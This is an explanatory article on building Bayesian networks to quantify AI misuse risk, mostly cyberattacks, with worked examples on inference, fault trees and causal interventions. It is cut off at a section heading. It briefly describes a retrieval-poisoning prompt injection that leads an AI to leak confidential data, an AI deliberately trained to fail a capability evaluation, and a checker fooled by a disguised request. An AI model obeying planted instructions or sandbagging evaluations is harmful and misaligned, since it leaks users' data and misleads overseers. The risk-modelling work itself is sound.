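# Bayesian networks for estimating risk from AI: inference, sampling, expert judgement and evaluation data

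## What is a Bayesian network, and why use one to estimate risk from AI?

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events, with a table of probabilities for each one. Events are drawn as points, and an arrow from one event to another means that the first affects how likely the second is. An event's table lists its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events with arrows pointing to it. From these tables, a computer, or a person if the network is small, can calculate how likely any event is and how much that probability should change when we learn something about another event. Researchers in medicine, engineering and ecology have long used these networks. Since 2025, a few groups have tried using them to estimate the harm that AI systems might do, chiefly by helping criminals break into computers.

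### What a capability test leaves out

Many leading AI companies publish a safety framework, a voluntary document that lists the abilities that would worry the company and the safeguards it will add if tests find them in a new model. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) call this approach "if-then", because reaching a certain level on an evaluation triggers a certain set of safeguards. They object that nobody measures the risk in this procedure, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

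When a model solves a hard hacking exercise, its score doesn't show how many criminals will get hold of the model, whether they will attack hospitals with old software or banks with large security teams, or what a victim will lose. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability score is an input to a risk model, and that developers have been treating it as the output.

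The wording of the thresholds is a separate problem. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed the cyber thresholds that companies had published by 2025. Most were yes/no cut-offs that included no probabilities. Many relied on words such as "meaningful" or "significant" that the companies did not define. Several left it unclear whether the model had to be dangerous in the hands of a novice or of an expert, which makes a great deal of difference in hacking. Most also compared a new model with the AI models already available, not with a world without AI help, so a series of small increases in risk could each look acceptable while the total grew. Some companies did set or propose numerical thresholds. The start-up Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find an unknown software flaw or break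 critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed a threshold at a doubling of productivity on key hacking tasks, but later dropped it. Some of these documents have since changed, including Anthropic's, which the company replaced in February 2026.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of limit, used in aviation. The US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. This limit applies to the bad outcome itself, and an engineer can assess whether a given design meets it.

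The people making these criticisms have an alternative to offer, and they object to using the tests alone. The tests are still useful because other people can rerun them and get roughly the same score. A probability of harm can't be checked this way, because it depends on the habits of criminals and the budgets of their victims, which no laboratory can reproduce. Jackson and colleagues themselves expect capability evaluations to remain among the most important parts of any threshold.

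### Risk as scenario, likelihood and severity

The usual starting point for measuring risk is Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). In their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. They define risk as the complete set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence.

They also separate risk from hazard. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than on a liner. In these terms, a dangerous AI capability is a hazard, and a safety framework that assesses only capabilities does not measure risk.

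Kaplan and Garrick want risk to be described by a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the chance of at least that much. They think the popular definition of risk as probability times consequence is misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For example, a certain loss of $10 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion have the same product. In the more recent methodology paper on AI risk, Murray and colleagues still define risk as a product of three factors: how often somebody sets off the chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm that results. But they use a range of values for each factor instead of a single figure, which lets them make claims of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages" and so keeps most of the benefit of the curve.

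Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a degree of belief, so it can apply to an event that has never happened. They set the scale with a lottery. If a basket holds 1,000 well-mixed coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, a probability of 0.3 is how confident you are that a blind draw will give a number of 300 or less. You can use the same scale for something that will happen once or not at all. They add that a shortage of data is no reason to avoid probability, since with plenty of data one could just count. Nearly every probability in an AI risk network is at least partly a degree of belief.

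### Nodes, arrows and tables

The points of the diagram are its nodes. A node stands for one uncertain quantity, often an event that either happens or does not, sometimes a number such as the count of attackers or the money lost. Where an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is the parent and the second the child. A node without parents is a root. The arrows may not form a loop, so that nobody who follows them can arrive back at the start. Each node has a conditional probability table, the list of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values; for a root this is a single, unconditional set. (When a node is a continuous quantity, a formula takes the place of the table.)

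Five yes/no nodes are enough to show how this works. All the numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real AI system.

| Node | "Yes" means | Parents | Probability of "yes" | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | The AI is highly capable | none | 0.3 | 1 |
| D | Defences are strong | none | 0.5 | 1 |
| E | The AI passes an evaluation | C | 0.9 if capable; 0.2 if not | 2 |
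| S | An attack succeeds | C and D | Capable AI: 0.40 against weak defences, 0.10 against strong. Less capable AI: 0.10 against weak, 0.02 against strong | 4 |
| H | Serious harm follows | S | 0.5 if the attack succeeds; 0 if not | 2 |

So the arrows run from C to E, from C and D to S, and from S to H. The evaluation tests for dangerous ability, so a pass is bad news. The test is imperfect. One in ten capable AIs fails it, perhaps because the testers prompted it badly, and one in five less capable AIs passes, perhaps because the questions leaked into its training data.

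The table needs 10 numbers. Without a network, describing the same five events would take a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each of the 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 ways the five could turn out together. The 32 probabilities have to add up to 1, so the last follows from the other 31. The joint distribution therefore needs 31 numbers, 21 more than the table.

By the ordinary rules of probability, anyone can build up a joint distribution one event at a time: the probability of C, times the probability of D given C, times that of E given C and D, times that of S given C, D and E, times that of H given all four. This is always true and saves nothing. The five factors need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 numbers, which is 31 again. The network shortens the factors. It lets D ignore C, lets E ignore D, lets S ignore E, and lets H ignore everything except S. What remains is P(C) × P(D) × P(E given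 C) × P(S given C and D) × P(H given S), with 1, 1, 2, 4 and 2 numbers. In general, for nodes x₁ to xₙ,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

where the sign ∏ means "multiply over all the nodes" and the upright bar means "given". This factorisation is the definition of a Bayesian network in one line. The ban on loops is there because the build-up has to take parents before their children, and in a loop no node could go first.

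Multiplying one number from each row gives the probability that the AI is capable, the defences are weak, the AI passes the evaluation, an attack succeeds and serious harm occurs. That probability is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Each arrow that the builder leaves out is a claim about the world, called conditional independence, and it can be wrong. Two events are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know whether the third happened, learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. In the example, a capable AI makes serious harm more likely, but only through the attack. Once you know that the attack succeeded, the probability of harm is 0.5 however capable the AI is. That may not be plausible, since a more capable AI might also help the attacker steal more once inside. The cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues do let the damage per attack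 vary with AI capability.

The missing arrow from E to S can be challenged too. Leaving it out assumes that the test result has no direct influence on the attack, which is false if the developer responds to a pass by adding safeguards. Adding the arrow would fix this, double the table for S to eight numbers and bring the total to 14. The network also has no arrow between C and D. Touzet and colleagues note that the same advances in AI could help attackers and improve defensive tools, in which case capability and defence would rise together and the network should have an arrow between them. Much of the method's appeal for risk work is that critics can point to a single arrow or table cell and say what is wrong with it.

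The more events there are, the more a network reduces the count of numbers needed. Twenty yes/no events have a joint distribution with 1,048,575 free numbers, while a network in which no node has more than three parents needs at most 160. But a yes/no node with k yes/no parents needs 2^k numbers, so a node with ten parents needs 1,024, each of which somebody has to estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists this growth among the method's limits, together with the ban on loops. The ban is a problem because attackers and defenders respond to each other, which forms a loop. The standard solution is to draw separate nodes for each period, so that this year's attacks feed into next year's defences, but this makes the network several times as large.

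### Three kinds of question

Inference means computing the probability of some nodes given observed values at others. The observed values are called evidence. A probability computed before taking the evidence into account is a prior, and the same probability updated on the evidence is a posterior. For a network of five nodes, inference is simple arithmetic on the probability tables.

The first use is to predict effects from their causes. In the example, the probability of serious harm before any evidence is observed is about 5.9%.

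Diagnosis reasons from effects to causes, against the direction of the arrows. Suppose serious harm has occurred and an investigator wants to know whether a highly capable AI was behind it. The harm raises the probability from 30% to 64%. If she then learns that the defences were strong, it rises to 68%, because a weak AI would have had little chance against them. C and D were independent at the outset and become linked only when somebody learns about their common effect. People judge this kind of link badly by intuition, which is a good reason to calculate it from the tables.

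The remaining use, which combines the other two, is to trace the effect of new evidence through the network. If the AI passes its evaluation, the probability that it is highly capable rises from 30% to 66%, which raises the probability of serious harm from 5.9% to 9.3%. If it fails, the probability of serious harm drops to 3.5%.

When we also account for defences, an AI that passed the capability test has a 3.6% chance of causing serious harm if defences are strong, while an AI that failed has a 5.8% chance if defences are weak. A capability threshold would flag the first AI and allow the second, even though the second situation is riskier. The numbers are invented, so they cannot show that this happens in practice, or how often. They do illustrate the case against capability thresholds, which is that a test result alone can rank two situations in the wrong order of risk.

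The example includes the scenario and likelihood from the full definition of risk, but for severity it only records whether the outcome is "serious". A network meant for actual use would replace H with a quantity, such as dollars lost in a year, and give the chance of exceeding each amount.

Not every published network supports all three uses. Murray and colleagues say that theirs contains too few probabilities for arbitrary inference. They wanted the overall probability that an attack succeeds, so they only needed to ask experts how likely each step is to succeed once the previous step has. The network can't generally be used to work out how likely one step was given that another succeeded.

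### Where the method comes from

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out Bayesian networks as a language for reasoning under uncertainty in a 1988 book. He later added the do-calculus, a mathematical method for predicting the effects of interventions, which can differ from what observations alone would suggest. In the example, learning that an AI failed its evaluation lowers the probability of harm to 3.5%. If a developer had trained the AI to fail the evaluation on purpose, the attack would be unaffected and the probability would stay at 5.9%. The network gives the right answer for interventions only if its arrows run from cause to effect, which the factorisation alone does not require. Touzet and colleagues call the causal structure a strong assumption that is difficult to validate fully.

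Bayesian networks have been used in medical diagnosis, fault detection, insurance and intelligence analysis, among other fields. The uses closest to AI risk are in fields where accidents are rare and records are sparse. In the thresholds paper, Jackson and colleagues cite networks that ecologists built from expert opinion where no field data existed, studies of ship collisions, and a model of how a small failure in one unit of a chemical plant can spread to the next. These examples don't prove that the method will work for AI, because ships and chemical plants change slowly, while AI models are old after a year.

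AI risk researchers were late to use Bayesian networks. In an early attempt to map routes to an AI catastrophe, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum (2017) used fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could produce it, but did not put numbers on them. In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, published three companion papers: the survey of methods by Touzet and colleagues, the six-step methodology, and the application to cyberattack, which writes each of its scenarios as a Bayesian network. The thresholds paper, published a month later by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley, still called the use of such networks in AI risk management "underexplored". Both groups began with cybercrime, where companies and governments have collected incident data for years and attackers already use AI.

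The Berkeley group prefers Bayesian networks to older tools. It argues that fault trees have a fixed structure that copes poorly with constant updating, and that Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a result from many random draws, typically needs historical data to draw from. The second reason is weaker than the first. Touzet and colleagues recommend simulation precisely where data are scarce, with experts supplying the ranges. Simulation also works alongside Bayesian networks, as in SaferAI's cyber study, which runs simulations through its networks.

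The people who build these models have not settled whether a Bayesian network is the right diagram for estimating AI risk. By September 2026 there were two leading proposals. SaferAI's takes one attack scenario at a time and breaks it into steps. Berkeley's would use a network to represent the wider system of attackers, defenders and AI capabilities, and to check whether the system as a whole crosses a limit. After a workshop with 22 experts, the *Open Problems* paper by Jackson and colleagues, who include people from both camps, reported no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which kind of AI risk. It also warned that two groups who modelled the same scenario in different ways would have trouble comparing their answers.

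## How is the path from an AI capability to harm turned into a network?

Before drawing the network, its builders have to choose a scenario specific enough for an expert to say which steps have to go right and which usually go wrong. One example is "A gang uses an AI to get ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays, into a hospital's computers." A scenario like "An AI helps criminals" is too vague to put a probability on.

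### Choosing a scenario

Murray and colleagues define a scenario by its actor, target and method of attack. For cybercrime, they take the actors from a five-level scale by the think tank RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from official lists of critical sectors such as banking, health care and transport. Combining these actors, targets and methods gives 560 scenarios, far too many to model. They drop the implausible ones (hobbyists rarely attack well-guarded defence sites) and favour those with a record of real incidents. Among the rest, they look for scenarios where AI could make an attacker more skilled, allow many more attempts, or enable an attack that used to be impossible.

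They acknowledge that this selection favours the kinds of attack that have already happened. For example, nobody could predict from incident records that an AI agent would attack self-driving cars with a self-spreading AI program, because the actor, target and method would all be new. They consider the omission tolerable because they look only twelve months ahead, but that would be a weak justification in a five-year forecast.

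Assessors can also start from the AI system and ask what it might do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) draws on methods that engineers use to assess nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors work through a catalogue with four headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each entry, they imagine that property at its highest plausible level, hold the others fixed, and look for harms that become possible. They also consider pairs of properties because, for example, knowledge of software flaws matters more in a system with internet access.

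They then trace a pathway with six elements. In one of their examples, an AI system can add outside documents to its reference library (the source). A criminal plants a document with hidden instructions (the first hazard), and the system files it (an intermediate step). Later the system retrieves the document while answering a routine query and acts on the instructions (the mechanism of spread). It forwards confidential data to an outsider (the final hazard), and somebody loses their privacy (the harm). Most of these elements would make natural nodes. The mechanism of spread belongs in the arrows and probability tables, because it determines how likely one event makes the next.

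Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately choose breadth over depth. Murray and colleagues object that this produces a "potentially overwhelming" choice of scenarios. Both have a point, and analysts could first use Wisakanto and colleagues' catalogue to find scenarios that the incident records lack, then use Murray and colleagues' narrower method to quantify a few of them.

### Frequency, success and harm

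Once they have a scenario, Murray and colleagues estimate its frequency, probability of success and harm. They split frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year, because AI could change the two for different reasons. More people may turn to crime if attacks become easier, while automation lets each attacker work faster. Each of these quantities gets a node, and the probability of success gets one for every step of the attack.

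Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year, 6% succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is 200 × 0.06 × $2 million = $24 million. (These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are invented.) Multiplying the averages gives the right answer only if the factors are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that the 200 and the 6% are averages over two equally likely scenarios. In one, the AI is capable, and there are 300 attempts with a 10% success rate. In the other, there are 100 attempts with a 2% success rate. The expected number of successes is then (30 + 2) / 2 = 16 rather than 12, and the expected loss rises to $32 million. A network can represent this correlation if AI capability is a parent of both the number of attempts and the success rate. Murray and colleagues say they do not model the link between the number of attackers and the overall chance of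 success, although one would expect more people to try when attacks work more often.

Deciding how finely to split the attack is harder. Small steps are easier to estimate, show where an attack tends to fail, and are more likely to match an existing test of AI ability. But each split limits the model to a particular method of attack. An expert asked whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything she knows about break-ins. If she has to give separate probabilities for finding an employee's address, writing a convincing email and stealing a password, her estimate leaves out break-ins that don't use email. And if several experts each have a different attack in mind, their combined estimate may not describe any attack that could really happen.

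Murray and colleagues keep splitting the path into smaller steps until an expert could estimate each one and the model covers each way that AI might help. They leave out steps that are useful to the attacker but not necessary, and steps that would fail for a reason the model already includes. They also stop splitting a step when data exist for its result but not for its parts. These rules of thumb are sensible, but two careful teams could follow them and still build different networks.

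### Translating fault trees and event trees

Engineers have drawn chains of failure for decades, and most of their diagrams convert easily into Bayesian networks. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to its causes. An event tree starts from a triggering event and works forwards, branching each time a safeguard holds or fails. A bow-tie diagram joins the two, with the causes of a critical event on the left and its consequences on the right.

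To convert a fault tree, the modeller makes each basic failure a root and each junction, or gate, a child of the events that feed into it. In an AND gate's probability table, the probability of "yes" is 1 if every parent is "yes" and 0 otherwise. For an OR gate, it is 0 if every parent is "no" and 1 otherwise. Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE gate for an attacker who must commit to one route. In their example, a thief can smuggle data out through disguised internet traffic or through an insider with a USB stick, but can't use both because of the risk of exposure.

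Say route A works with probability 0.3 and route B with probability 0.2, independently of each other.

| Gate | Meaning | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both | P(A) × P(B) | 0.06 |
| OR | Either is enough, and he can try both | P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) | 0.44 |
| CHOICE | He tries only one, picking A three times in four | 0.75 × P(A) + 0.25 × P(B) | 0.275 |

The OR rule subtracts the product because adding the two probabilities double-counts the cases where both routes work. If the routes are not independent, P(A and B) replaces the product in the AND and OR rules. The CHOICE result is an average, so it can never be higher than the better route's probability of success. An analyst who uses OR when the attacker has to choose one route will overstate the risk, in this example by more than half.

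Networks handle repeated events better than trees do. Suppose an attacker who gets in by either of two routes must then switch off the same backups, which works half the time. The complete routes have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10, and the OR rule gives a 0.235 chance that at least one works. This is too high because the rule treats the routes as independent, when both depend on switching off the same backups. The attacker has a 0.44 chance of getting in and a 0.5 chance of then switching off the backups, so the correct answer is 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22. A network represents the backups as a single node, which makes this mistake hard to make.

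To turn an event tree into a network, each branching point becomes a node, with arrows from any earlier events that affect its probability. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases a model that can write convincing phishing messages, emails that trick people into giving up passwords. The branching points are whether anybody adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences then detect the new method and, if they don't, whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. A branch of the tree ends when no further questions apply, but a network keeps all its nodes in every case. Its tables therefore need an entry such as "not applicable" for the defences when nobody has launched an attack. When a scenario has many branches that end early, the tree may be easier to read.

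The nuclear industry uses both kinds of tree together. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, prepared for the US regulator, used event trees for the course of an accident and fault trees for the chance that each safety system would fail. The approach gained influence after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, in which equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that was hard to predict with the older methods. Nuclear analysts now estimate, in three stages, the frequency of damage to the reactor core, the chance that radioactive material escapes, and the effects on people and land nearby. An AI risk network could use the same division, with separate teams working on capability, attack and damage.

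The probabilities in the tables would be harder to copy from engineering. An engineer can test a pump to find how often it fails, but a neural network has no parts that can be tested this way. Wisakanto and colleagues write that, to a traditional risk assessor, a neural network is like a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

Touzet and colleagues also found that none of the five industries they compared relies on probabilities alone. An aircraft must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Banks must pass fixed stress tests. The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight bars probabilistic estimates from certification because nobody can verify them. Submarine engineers still use fault and event trees to find the routes to disaster, but they must then prove that the boat would withstand each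 one. In a network, such a proof would let the modeller enter a probability of zero in a table. AI developers have few such proofs, so nearly every cell in an AI network's tables needs an estimate.

### Multiplying the steps

Many attacks succeed only if every step does. The rule for combining the steps comes from the definition of conditional probability: the chance that two things both happen is the chance of one, times the chance of the other given the first, or P(s₁, s₂) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁). Treat that pair as a single event, add a third step, and the same definition gives P(s₁, s₂, s₃) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × P(s₃ given s₁ and s₂). Continuing in this way,

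P(s₁, …, sₙ) = ∏ P(sᵢ given s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

This holds for any events, independent or not. But the last probability depends on all the earlier events, and an expert can't easily keep nine successes in mind while estimating the probability of a tenth.

Someone estimating the probability of a step often needs to consider only the step before it. If a gang's ransomware is running on a hospital's server, the gang must already have got in, so adding "the gang got in" to the condition changes nothing. Whenever success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, conditioning on that step alone is exact. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simple example that multiplies three probabilities: that a capability exists, that somebody misuses it given that it exists, and that harm occurs given misuse. Nobody can misuse a capability that doesn't exist, so the probability of harm given misuse doesn't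 need to be conditioned on the capability's existence as well.

Other steps don't require one another. A gang can write working ransomware without having stolen a password, or steal a password without having written ransomware. If a third step depends on both, conditioning it on only one of them assumes that, once you know whether that one happened, knowing about the other wouldn't change the third step's probability. This assumption is often false.

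Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place likelihoods in broad bands, most of which are a factor of ten or more apart, and severity on a six-point scale. Broad bands reflect how little anyone knows better than exact probabilities would, but the uncertainty grows quickly when the probabilities of several steps are multiplied. If each of three steps lies in a band that spans a factor of ten, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

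### When one cause lies behind several steps

Suppose an attack has two steps. Each succeeds with probability 0.8 if the AI is capable and 0.2 if it isn't, and the AI is equally likely to be capable or not. Both steps succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the AI is capable and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it isn't, which averages to 0.34. Each step succeeds half the time overall, but multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives 0.25, which is too low because both steps depend on the same capability.

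The difference arises because the first success is evidence that the AI is capable. It raises the probability that the AI is capable from 0.5 to 0.8, and so raises the probability of a second success from 0.5 to 0.68. The product rule then gives 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. The mistake was to multiply by 0.5, which is the probability of the second success when we don't know the result of the first.

With three steps the gap widens. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.26, while multiplying the averages gives 0.125. Conditioning only on the previous step also gives too low an answer. Two successes are stronger evidence of a capable AI than one, so the third step succeeds with probability 0.76 after two successes. An analyst who conditions on the second step but not the first would use 0.68 again and get 0.23 for the whole attack. With ten steps, multiplying the averages gives about 0.001, while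 the right answer is 0.054, about 55 times higher. Treating steps as independent can therefore make a long chain of moderately likely steps look much safer than it is.

A shared cause has the opposite effect on alternative routes. If either step would be enough, assuming independence gives a 0.75 chance that at least one works, but the right figure is 0.66 because the two tend to fail together. Ignoring shared causes can therefore make an estimate too high or too low.

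To fix this, modellers can draw the shared cause as a node with an arrow to each step it affects. Murray and colleagues recommend this for causes such as the attacker's skill. When the cause is unknown, they suggest copulas, mathematical functions that link several uncertain quantities without changing their individual distributions. They left copulas out of their own cyber models for simplicity.

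They also deal with part of the problem by fixing the type of attacker, the type of target and the level of AI ability before they ask for any probabilities. In the two-step example, if we know that the AI is capable, the steps are independent again and 0.64 is correct. Differences remain within each type, though. Not all hospitals patch their software, for example, and a gang that gets through the first step has probably found one that doesn't. An expert's answer will account for this only if she imagines the attacks that have survived so far, rather than a typical attack at each step.

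Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of possible links grows faster than the number of quantities: five quantities form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Most current models, they say, assume that their parameters are independent and rarely justify it. Touzet and colleagues make a similar complaint about FAIR, a method that companies use to put cyber risk into money. Its users often assume that the factors are independent, which can understate the largest losses. (Shared doubt about the probabilities themselves creates another link between steps, which modellers usually handle by sampling.)

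### Keeping the tables small

Every shared cause adds an arrow, and every extra yes/no parent doubles the size of the child's probability table. Three common methods limit this growth, and each adds an assumption.

The noisy-OR rule applies when several causes can each produce an effect without help from the others. The modeller estimates, for each cause, the probability pⱼ that it would produce the effect alone. The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, so

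P(effect) = 1 − ∏ (1 − pⱼ), multiplied over the causes that are present.

With three causes of strength 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, all present, the probability of the effect is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50. Ten parents now need ten numbers instead of 1,024. Most versions add one more number, called the leak, for causes the modeller has not thought of. A leak of 0.05 would raise the result to 0.52 and leave a 5% chance of the effect even when all the listed causes are absent. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have not listed every path to success. The zero leak lowers their estimates by an unknown amount.

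Noisy-OR gives wrong answers when causes only work together or when one counteracts another. In the example network from the previous section, strong defences make a successful attack less likely, so noisy-OR would be the wrong rule for combining capability and defences.

Ranked nodes suit quantities that people judge on a scale, such as attacker skill from "very low" to "very high". The modeller treats the levels as equal slices of a range from 0 to 1 and gives each parent a weight. A computer then fills in the child's table, centring the child's level on the weighted average of its parents, with some spread around it. If a node and its three parents all have five levels, the full table needs 500 numbers (125 rows with four free numbers in each), while the ranked version needs only three weights and a figure for the spread. However, a weighted average assumes that effects are gradual, so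 it will miss the jump if AI makes no difference to an attack until it can do one particular thing and then makes a large difference.

Finally, the modeller can group parents under intermediate nodes. A node with eight yes/no parents needs 256 numbers. If four of the parents feed into "the attacker is well equipped" and the other four into "the target is exposed", the two intermediate nodes need 16 numbers each and the original node needs 4, for a total of 36. This works if the parents affect the original node only through the intermediate nodes. For example, once we know that the attacker is well equipped, it should make no difference whether he has money or talent. If it does make a difference, the intermediate node needs more levels, or the parent responsible needs its own arrow to the original node.

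### Causal and predictive arrows

Murray and colleagues use an arrow to mean that one event comes before another or directly influences it. Which of the two it means doesn't matter much when estimating the chance of an attack, but it does when estimating what a safeguard would achieve.

Suppose developers can add a filter that refuses hacking requests and halves the chance of a successful attack. Without the filter, an attack succeeds with probability 0.25 if the AI is capable and 0.06 if it isn't, which are the averages over strong and weak defences in the example network. With the filter, the probabilities are 0.125 and 0.03. As before, 30% of AIs are capable. Developers worry more about the capable ones, so they put the filter on 90% of them and 10% of the rest.

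Most of the filtered AIs are capable ones, which would have been more dangerous anyway. Simply comparing the two groups therefore makes the filter seem harmful, with successful attacks in 10.5% of cases with the filter and 6.9% without it.

Pearl's do-operator separates the two questions. P(attack given filter) is the chance of an attack among the AIs that happen to have the filter. P(attack given do(filter)) is the chance if somebody puts the filter on every AI, whatever its ability. To calculate it, we delete all arrows into the filter node, set that node to "yes" and leave the other tables unchanged. Capability goes back to its original 30%, and the chance of an attack is 0.3 × 0.125 + 0.7 × 0.03, or 5.9%. With the filter removed from every AI, it is 11.7%, so the filter halves the risk, as we assumed at the start.

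If one arrow is reversed, so that it runs from the filter to capability, and the tables are recalculated to match, the new network gives exactly the same probability to every combination of events, so observational data cannot be used to distinguish the two networks. But the do-calculation now has no arrow into the filter node to delete, so it gives 10.5% and 6.9%, and a developer who trusted it would remove the filter. Only knowledge of how developers behave, or an experiment that assigns filters at random, can show which way the arrow should run.

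A safeguard can also change behaviour that the probability tables hold fixed. The attacker in the earlier example picks route A three times in four and succeeds with probability 0.275. If a defender closes route A and the attacker still tries it as often as before, his chance of success falls to 0.05. If he notices and switches to route B every time, it falls only to 0.2. To represent this response, the modeller needs an arrow from the defender's action to the attacker's choice.

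### Attackers and defenders who respond to each other

Defenders also react to what attackers do, which would require a second arrow in the opposite direction. The two arrows would form a loop, which a Bayesian network doesn't allow. Engineers who care mainly about loops often use a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which describes a system as a set of controllers and the feedback they receive. In an AI example from Touzet and colleagues, an automated checker approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure while the human override is delayed. The method is good for finding ways control might fail, but it doesn't provide a probability.

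To keep the probabilities, the modeller has to unroll the loop into separate periods. In the example network, suppose the AI stays the same, but next year's defences are strong with probability 0.8 if an attack succeeds this year and 0.5 otherwise. The chance of a successful attack then falls from 11.7% in the first year to 10.9% in the second. The fall is small because most years pass without a successful attack, so there is usually no reason to spend more on defence. The second year needs only two new numbers because the table for attack success can be reused. This assumes that the table still holds next year, which is doubtful when AI models change within months.

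The length of the period also matters. Touzet and colleagues describe an attacker whose first 100 phishing attempts fail and who uses what he learned to design the 101st. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. An attacker who learns will do better than that, and a network with one node per year can't represent the learning. But 100 attempts against the same well-defended company all face the same defences, which makes them more likely to fail together, so the true figure could also be lower than 63%.

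Murray and colleagues chose a static network that covers a single year because the period is short and data are scarce. Models that follow events through time need many more quantities, few of which anyone has observed. A static network seems a reasonable choice for a one-year estimate, provided that attackers and defenders don't adapt much within the year.

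## How are exact answers computed?

A network's arrows and tables determine every probability involving its variables. Computing one takes only multiplication and addition, but it can take a great deal of both. A pocket calculator is enough to go through every combination of values in the five-node example from the first section, but forty yes/no nodes have about a trillion combinations. The methods below give the same answers with less work. "Exact" describes only the arithmetic, so a result computed from guesses in the tables is still a guess.

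### Adding up every case

The most direct method is enumeration. List every combination of outcomes, multiply one number from each table to get its probability, and add up the combinations that match the question. Serious harm occurs in 16 of the example's 32 combinations. In eight of those the attack fails, and because harm never follows a failed attack, they contribute nothing. The other eight are:

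| AI | Defences | Evaluation | Probability, with a successful attack and serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | Weak | Passed | 0.02700 |
| Capable | Weak | Failed | 0.00300 |
| Capable | Strong | Passed | 0.00675 |
| Capable | Strong | Failed | 0.00075 |
| Less capable | Weak | Passed | 0.00350 |
| Less capable | Weak | Failed | 0.01400 |
| Less capable | Strong | Passed | 0.00070 |
| Less capable | Strong | Failed | 0.00280 |

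The rows with serious harm add up to 0.0585, the 5.9% given in the first section. A conditional probability is the total for the rows that match both the question and the evidence, divided by the total for the rows that match the evidence. The four rows with both serious harm and a capable AI add up to 0.0375. If serious harm has occurred, the probability that the AI was capable is 0.0375 / 0.0585, or 0.641.

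### Summing out one node at a time

Enumeration repeats a lot of work. For example, all four rows with a capable AI contain the factor 0.3, so it would be quicker to add first and multiply by 0.3 once. Variable elimination does this systematically. Its basic step, which Zhang and Poole describe in *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference*, is to remove a node by collecting the tables that include it, multiplying them together, summing over the node's values, and putting the resulting smaller table back. This saves work because the remaining tables stay as they are.

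To find the probability of harm in the example, start with E, the evaluation. Only one table mentions it, and adding over pass and fail gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 for a capable AI and 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 for a less capable one. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so E drops out. (An event that nobody has observed, and that leads to nothing else of interest, can always be ignored.)

Next, sum out D, the state of the defences:

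P(S given C) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25
P(S given not C) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06

Summing out C gives P(S) = 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.117. Half of successful attacks lead to serious harm, so P(H) = 0.0585, as before. This took seven multiplications and three additions, compared with 32 multiplications and seven additions for enumeration, even after leaving out the zero rows.

We enter evidence by deleting the table entries that conflict with it before removing any nodes. If the AI passes its evaluation, only the entries 0.9 and 0.2 remain in the table for E. Multiplying them by the prior probabilities of C gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Their sum, 0.41, is the probability of a pass, and dividing 0.27 by it gives P(C | pass) = 0.659. The probability of harm is then (0.659 × 0.25 + 0.341 × 0.06) × 0.5 = 0.0926.

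If the AI fails the evaluation, the two products are 0.03 and 0.56, which gives P(C) = 0.051 and P(H) = 0.0348. Failing makes the AI about six times less likely to be capable, but it reduces the risk of harm by less than half, because less capable AIs also help some attacks succeed. The probability of harm would be 3% if we knew the AI was less capable and 12.5% if we knew it was capable. No result from the evaluation, however good the evaluation is, could move the estimate outside that range.

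### Two causes of one event

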